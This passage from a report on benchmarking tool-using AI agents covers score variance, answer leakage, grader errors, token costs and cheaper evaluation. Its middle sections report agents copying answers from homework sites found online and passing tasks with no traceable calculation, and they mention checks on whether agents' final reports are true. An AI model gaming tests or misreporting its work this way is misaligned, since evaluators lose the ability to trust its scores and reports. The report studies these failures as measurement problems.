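$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Averaging these over all tasks gives pass@k and pass^k. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, Bjarnason and colleagues found a single-run average of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. A map agent gets one attempt at a traveller's question, so the average of several single runs is the fairest main score, and pass^k shows how reliably the agent succeeds.

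Even five runs per task may be too few to measure how much an agent's results vary. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks and found that the outcome changed between pass, partial credit and fail on 25.3% of them. When they repeated the experiment on 50 of those tasks, the outcome changed on 46.0%.

### Passes that an agent did not earn

Scores can also be too high when an agent with web access finds the test itself online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such leaks in runs of Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished three kinds. In the mildest, a search returns links to places that host the test. In the next, the agent opens a page containing the question or its source passage. In the worst, the page also contains the answer.

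The agent opened a page with the answer on 507 of 2,089 questions (about 24%) from MedMCQA, an older test that many exam-preparation sites have copied, but on only 3 of 149 questions from the newer Humanity's Last Exam. Once it had found the answer, it was right 96–98% of the time on the three older tests, but only 73% on the harder MedXpertQA. In one run, it copied the answer from Chegg, a homework site, and abandoned its own reasoning.

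Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. A rough calculation for MedMCQA gives a similar figure. The agent got 84% right when its searches returned suspicious links but no leaked question or answer, and about 97% when they returned the answer. If the leaked questions were otherwise no easier, the leaks added 13 points on 24% of the questions, or about 3 points overall. Some leaks probably went unnoticed, since on one of the tests the detector found 83.3% of the leaks that people identified.

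MapEval's agents had no web search, so they could not look up its answers online. But Dihan and colleagues have published the questions and answers, so later models may have trained on them.

Sediqin and colleagues tested five models on 108 professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam to see whether agents passed any without doing the work. They tried to trace each correct value to a command the agent had run or a file it had read. Claude Opus 5 had no traceable source for its answer in 1 of 22 passes, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none in 10 of 21. In those passes, the record contains no evidence of the calculation the task was meant to test, though this doesn't prove intent to cheat.

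They also reran each task's own grader on the saved output, checked whether the agent's final report was true, and repeated the runs. Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) survived all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line, 76 of 180 did (42.2%). Some of the rejected passes were correct answers that the agent couldn't reproduce or whose grader would not run again offline. Of the 180 Terminal-Bench passes, 68 failed in at least one of the five runs.

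Loose checks raise scores as well. Xiao and Cai tested a task in TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, in which the agent must tell each manager the cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. The scorer checks only the cost. Xiao and Cai sent replies that gave the right cost but the wrong answer about the budget, and the replies received full credit.

### Failures that were successes

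Strict checks have the opposite effect. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five tests in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two language models read every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

| Test | Failures reviewed | Valid result rejected | Task was broken | Wrongly scored (%) |
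|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3 |

The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the rates for single tests are much less certain. One WebArena agent correctly listed the five requested posts and still failed. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, a CAPTCHA blocked an agent that was looking for a restaurant. Reviewers often disagreed about the difficult cases. Different models and groups judged between 7.7% and 20.2% of the 104 human-reviewed runs to be wrongly scored.

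*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a program that checks recorded runs. The program disagreed with the official label on 81 of 814 runs. On OSWorld, it passed 28 runs that the official scorer had failed, and the official scorer was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to check benchmark tasks for faults. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and in 20.6% of the tasks that involve agents or tools. Reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. Typical faults include a missing instruction and a checker that rejects a correct program because it lacks a final blank line. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench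 2, though some of that rise may come from removing hard tasks.

Whether the errors an audit finds raise or lower scores depends on the scorer and on which runs the auditors read. Dong and colleagues read only failures, so they could find only errors that lowered scores. Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders on both passes and failures from Agents' Last Exam. Between 2 and 9 recorded passes per model turned out to be failures, and only one or two failures turned out to be passes. Scorers that demand one exact text or final state mostly make scores too low, while those that check only part of the result or rely on a lenient judge mostly make them too high.

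Correcting scoring errors can raise or lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 computer tasks. Applying the rates that Dong and colleagues found to the 60 failures adds about 6 passes and removes about 3 broken tasks, which raises the score to 48%. But *The Art of Building Verifiers* reports that when an expert checked 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench annotators had labelled successes, 8 were failures. If the same share of the 40 passes were wrong, correcting those too would lower the score to 37%. That sample is small and may not represent other tests, but it shows why auditing only the failures can't establish an agent's true accuracy.

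## What many tool calls cost, and how cost shapes results

Researchers could remove much of the uncertainty in an agent's score by asking more questions and running each one several times. They often don't, because agent runs are expensive and their cost grows faster than the number of tool calls. Budgets therefore influence which models researchers test as agents, how often, and for how many steps.

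### Why the bill outgrows the number of calls

Model providers charge by the token, and the text a model writes (output) costs more per token than the text it reads (input). A model keeps no record of earlier requests, so the scaffold normally resends the whole context at every step. The tester therefore pays for the first observation again at every later step.

Let $s$ be the number of tokens in the fixed prompt, which contains the instructions, schemas and question. Let $d$ be the number of tokens that each call adds, counting the thought, the request and the observation. An agent that makes $n$ calls sends the model $n+1$ requests, because it needs one more for the final answer. The request after $k$ calls contains $s + kd$ tokens, so the total input is

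$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}(s+kd) = (n+1)s + d\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

With $s = 1{,}500$ and $d = 500$, a question that takes two calls uses 4,500 + 1,500 = 6,000 input tokens. The Tokyo question about sights within walking distance takes 15 calls and uses 24,000 + 60,000 = 84,000 tokens, which is 14 times as many tokens for 7.5 times as many calls. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for long conversations, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that ReAct-style agents use orders of magnitude more tokens per session than systems that retrieve documents once and answer. The formula gives only a typical total. *TokenCast* (2026) reports that two runs of the same agent task can differ in token use by a factor of up to 30.

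Prompt caching makes the repeated text cheaper. The provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt starts with exactly the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of reused tokens at roughly a tenth of the normal price. In the 15-call run, 75,000 of the 84,000 tokens are repeats, so they cost as much as 7,500 new ones, and the bill falls by about 80%. The bill still grows quadratically, but more slowly. Savings vary by provider. In long agent tasks, *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured 78.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45.9% with GPT-4o and 41.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scaffold that prints the current time at the top of every prompt would save almost nothing, because no two prompts would start with the same text.

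Parallel calls reduce the number of requests. On the Tokyo question, an agent could look up all five places at once and then fetch all ten walking times at once. It would send three requests with 1,500, 4,000 and 9,000 tokens, or 14,500 in total. This works only when the calls in a batch don't depend on each other.

A scaffold can also shorten old observations. Halving $d$ to 250 would cut the 15-call run from 84,000 tokens to 54,000. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) replaces each past step with a brief record of the tool, the subgoal and the result. For map questions, the record would have to include place identifiers, since the agent needs them for later calls. Rewriting old text also breaks the exact match that caching requires, so a shorter context can cost more than a longer cached one.

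Planning before calling tools saves tokens too, but may lower accuracy. On *MobilityBench* (2026), a route-planning test with map tools, ReAct agents used about 35% more input tokens than agents that planned first, but generally completed more tasks.

### Fees, waiting and graders

The service may also charge for each call, and with a cheap model these charges can exceed the cost of the tokens. If a map service charged half a cent per call, three calls would cost 1.5 cents, about ten times what GPT-4o-mini's tokens cost for a typical map question. Li and colleagues spent $4.67 on services and $1.89 on models when they tested how commercial services handle badly written requests. Much of the $4.67 went to testing the services directly, so the ratio would be different in an ordinary agent test.

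Agents also take longer. *Spatial-Agent* reports that with GPT-4o-mini, a direct answer to a map question took 0.6 seconds, while a ReAct agent took 7.6 seconds on nearby places and 12.3 seconds on trips. At ten seconds each, 300 questions take 50 minutes one at a time. Running them in parallel is faster until the service starts rejecting requests.

Multiple-choice answers cost almost nothing to grade, but longer work may need a model as grader. PaperBench, an OpenAI test, asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and checks the results against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the agent's model fees at about $8,000 and grading with o3-mini at $1,320. Grading with o1 would cost about $16,600, twice the agent's fees.

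### Measured bills

*Spatial-Agent* reports how many tokens GPT-4o-mini used per map question in four set-ups. The costs below are for the 280 answerable questions, at the paper's prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

| Set-up | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question | Cost of 280 questions ($) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no tools | 1,500 | 50 | 0.07 | 90 |
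| ReAct | 7,354 | 735 | 0.43 | 90 |
| Spatial-Agent | 9,185 | 1,451 | 0.63 | 124 |
| Reflexion | 10,964 | 1,271 | 0.67 | 104 |

ReAct cost six times as much as a direct answer and got no more questions right. Spatial-Agent cost 20 cents more than ReAct and got 34 more questions right, so it was better value among the agents. The ReAct figure fits the formula, which gives 6,000 tokens for two calls and 9,000 for three.

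These bills are tiny because map questions are short and the model is cheap. Other agent tests cost hundreds of dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the model fees for runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

| Benchmark (tasks) | Median cost of one run ($) | Highest cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web, web browsing (300) | 276 | 1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (50) | 163 | 1,600 |
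| GAIA, general assistance (165) | 140 | 2,829 |
| SciCode, scientific programming (65) | 67 | 625 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, rerunning research code (45) | 66 | 510 |
| USACO, competitive programming (307) | 56 | 276 |
| τ-bench Airline, customer service (50) | 22 | 180 |

The median costs in Ndzomga's table add up to $790 for testing one agent on seven benchmarks with 982 tasks, or about 80 cents per task. Ndzomga gives roughly $800 as the median for all eight selected benchmarks from the leaderboard, but the table leaves out Terminal-Bench, which comes from a different leaderboard that doesn't publish detailed costs. An agent built on an expensive model can cost several times as much.

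Running a benchmark was still expensive in 2026. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 costs for one pass with OpenHands, a widely used programming scaffold. Running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GAIA, Claude 5 cost $1,305 and GPT-5.5 cost $122. A tester therefore can't estimate the cost of one benchmark from the cost of another, even with the same models and scaffold.

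Spending more doesn't guarantee a better score. Hugging Face notes that on Online Mind2Web, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes between comparing agents' scores at a fixed level of spending and comparing how much each agent spends to reach a fixed score. The second comparison shows which agent is cheaper, but gives no finite figure for an agent that never reaches the target score.

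### What a small budget does to the evidence

Dihan and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with the facts supplied but only four of them as agents. Their reasons included the small models' poor scores and "the excessive number of calls" to the models and the map service. Leaving out weak models probably made open-weight agents look better on average, but they also left out Qwen2.5-72B, the third-best open-weight model with the facts supplied. When Hasan and colleagues later ran it as an agent, it beat all four open-weight agents in MapEval.

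On the map questions, the main obstacle was more likely map-service fees, hardware for the open-weight models or the researchers' time than token prices. By the *Spatial-Agent* counts, one pass of GPT-4o-mini over all 300 questions costs under 50 cents, and a model 20 times as expensive would cost about $9.

Dihan and colleagues also kept the test to 700 questions to limit its cost. A small question set increases sampling error, though it doesn't raise or lower an agent's score on average. Halving that error takes four times as many questions, which costs four times as much. Small sets do bias the winner's score upward, because when several similar agents are compared on a short test, the one that comes first usually owes its rank partly to luck.

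Single runs also tend to put the luckiest agent first. If a team reruns a disappointing result but keeps a good one, its published score will be too high. Repeating runs is expensive on large tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 in total to run each combination it tested once, and Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000.

Low step limits make scores too low, and affect some agents more than others. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same ReAct agents limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages on questions such as which of four research papers would attract the most citations. Accuracy rose with the limit for most models. Claude models gained the most, while GPT models tended to level off sooner, so the choice of limit changes the gaps between models. Of 1,759 runs that the team analysed with a model as judge, 28.7% hit the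 limit before finishing. More than half of those involved looping, however, and in at least some of them a higher limit would have allowed more looping.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested much larger token budgets. In *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a fixed budget also understates how fast models are improving. The extra tokens didn't help on HealthBench, a healthcare test. AISI concludes that a larger budget helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

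Most map questions need far less. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. ReAct's 7,354 tokens per map question fit that pattern. A low limit would mainly affect questions like the Tokyo one, lowering trip scores and leaving place scores almost unchanged. A tester can check for this by raising the limit on a sample of questions until the score stops rising.

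### Running fewer tasks

The most direct way to save money is to run only part of the test. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This follows a statistical theory of exams, in which a result carries information about an agent's ability in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 for a task with even odds, about 0.05 for one that 95% of agents solve, and zero for one that all agents pass or all fail, since such a task can't distinguish between them.

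The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, and largely preserved the ranking of agents. Ndzomga measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged above 0.9 on every benchmark with enough tasks in the middle range. On SciCode, only four of 65 tasks fell in that range, and the average was 0.74.

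Absolute scores were much harder to predict than rankings when agents used scaffolds missing from the earlier data. Ndzomga predicted agents' full scores from a subset of each benchmark, using the best selection method for that benchmark. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when the earlier data included the agents' scaffolds, but 65% when it didn't. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

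For example, suppose a test has 30 easy tasks, 50 medium ones and 20 very hard ones. One agent solves 29 easy, 25 medium and 1 very hard task, and another solves 30, 40 and 6. On the full test they score 55% and 76%. On the medium tasks alone they score 50% and 80%. The agents rank in the same order, but the medium tasks give the wrong full-test score for both and widen the gap from 21 points to 30.

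The filter is unsuitable for measuring how much accuracy falls when an agent has to fetch its own facts, because it would discard questions that almost every agent fails for lack of evidence, and those failures are part of the fall. It also needs complete task-by-task results from at least five to ten earlier agents. A large jump in ability can make the selected tasks useless, because the new models solve nearly all of them.

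Developers who change an agent every week instead want to know whether its own score has moved. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, group tasks by how many earlier runs solved them, then pick the tasks in each group whose past trajectories are most typical. They measure similarity by converting each trajectory to a list of numbers. Running the selected 10% of tasks cut token use from 3.44 billion to 345 million, with a median error below 5 percentage points and a worst case of about 9.

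Random choice within the same groups was almost as accurate on average but riskier. In one draw of 12 tasks, the agent solved all 12, although it solved only 43% of the full set. The more careful method estimated 42%. Even so, an error of 4 or 5 points is larger than most improvements developers hope to detect, so they can use a 10% subset to find a serious fault but not to confirm a 2-point gain.

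### Stopping early and reusing replies

Many runs continue after their outcome is effectively settled. A programming agent may make the correct one-line fix and then take 20 more steps to test it, or repeat a failing edit until it hits the limit. Shi and colleagues trained two small programs on other agents' past runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Both programs check the run so far at every step, and when either program's confidence is high enough, the scaffold stops the agent and records the predicted result.

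Across three benchmarks, this removed 13% to 26% of steps and 29% to 44% of input tokens. The token savings are larger because the last steps have the longest contexts. In the 15-call example, stopping after 12 of the 16 requests removes a quarter of the requests and cuts input by 39%, from 84,000 tokens to 51,000.

Agents' scores moved by one or two points on average, and the rank correlation with the full results was between 0.959 and 0.994. The failure predictor was correct about 89% to 97% of the time at the recommended settings, but the success predictor was reliable only on SWE-bench Verified. On the other two benchmarks, Shi and colleagues therefore ranked agents with the failure predictor alone, which can only lower a score. One top agent on Terminal-Bench lost 4.6 points, more than the average change. This method lowers the scores of agents that start badly and recover, although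 a test of tool use should reward that ability.

Early stopping helps little on most map questions, because they take only two or three calls. Shi and colleagues excluded runs shorter than ten steps from their training data.

Reusing the service's replies works best on short, repetitive tests. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, 12 models made 815 tool calls, but only 44 of them were distinct, so 88 executions on the live services replaced 2,445. At one call every four seconds, the team's pace to avoid throttling, that is about 6 minutes instead of 2.7 hours. So many calls overlapped because the models had only a few tasks and three arguments to fill in. Agents that word their own searches on 300 different questions would repeat each other's calls less often.

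Reusing stored API replies saves fees and waiting time but no model tokens, because the model still has to read every reply. It doesn't change accuracy as long as the service's answers stay the same.

| Method | Saving | Ranking of agents | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of middling difficulty | 44–70% of tasks | Mostly survives | Unreliable |
| Typical 10% of tasks | About 90% of tokens | Not the aim | Median error under 5 points |
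| Stopping early | 29–44% of input tokens | Mostly survives | Off by 1–2 points on average |
| Reusing tool replies | 96% of service calls in one study | Unaffected if the data are stable | Unaffected if the data are stable |

Combining these methods by removing 58% of the tasks and a third of the tokens from the rest would leave 28% of the original bill, but it would also combine their errors. Ndzomga recommends using the reduced set for routine comparisons and returning to the full test after a large jump in ability. A team with access to MapEval's stored map data could run the full test every time, since five passes over all 300 questions with GPT-4o-mini as a ReAct agent would cost about $2.30 in tokens.
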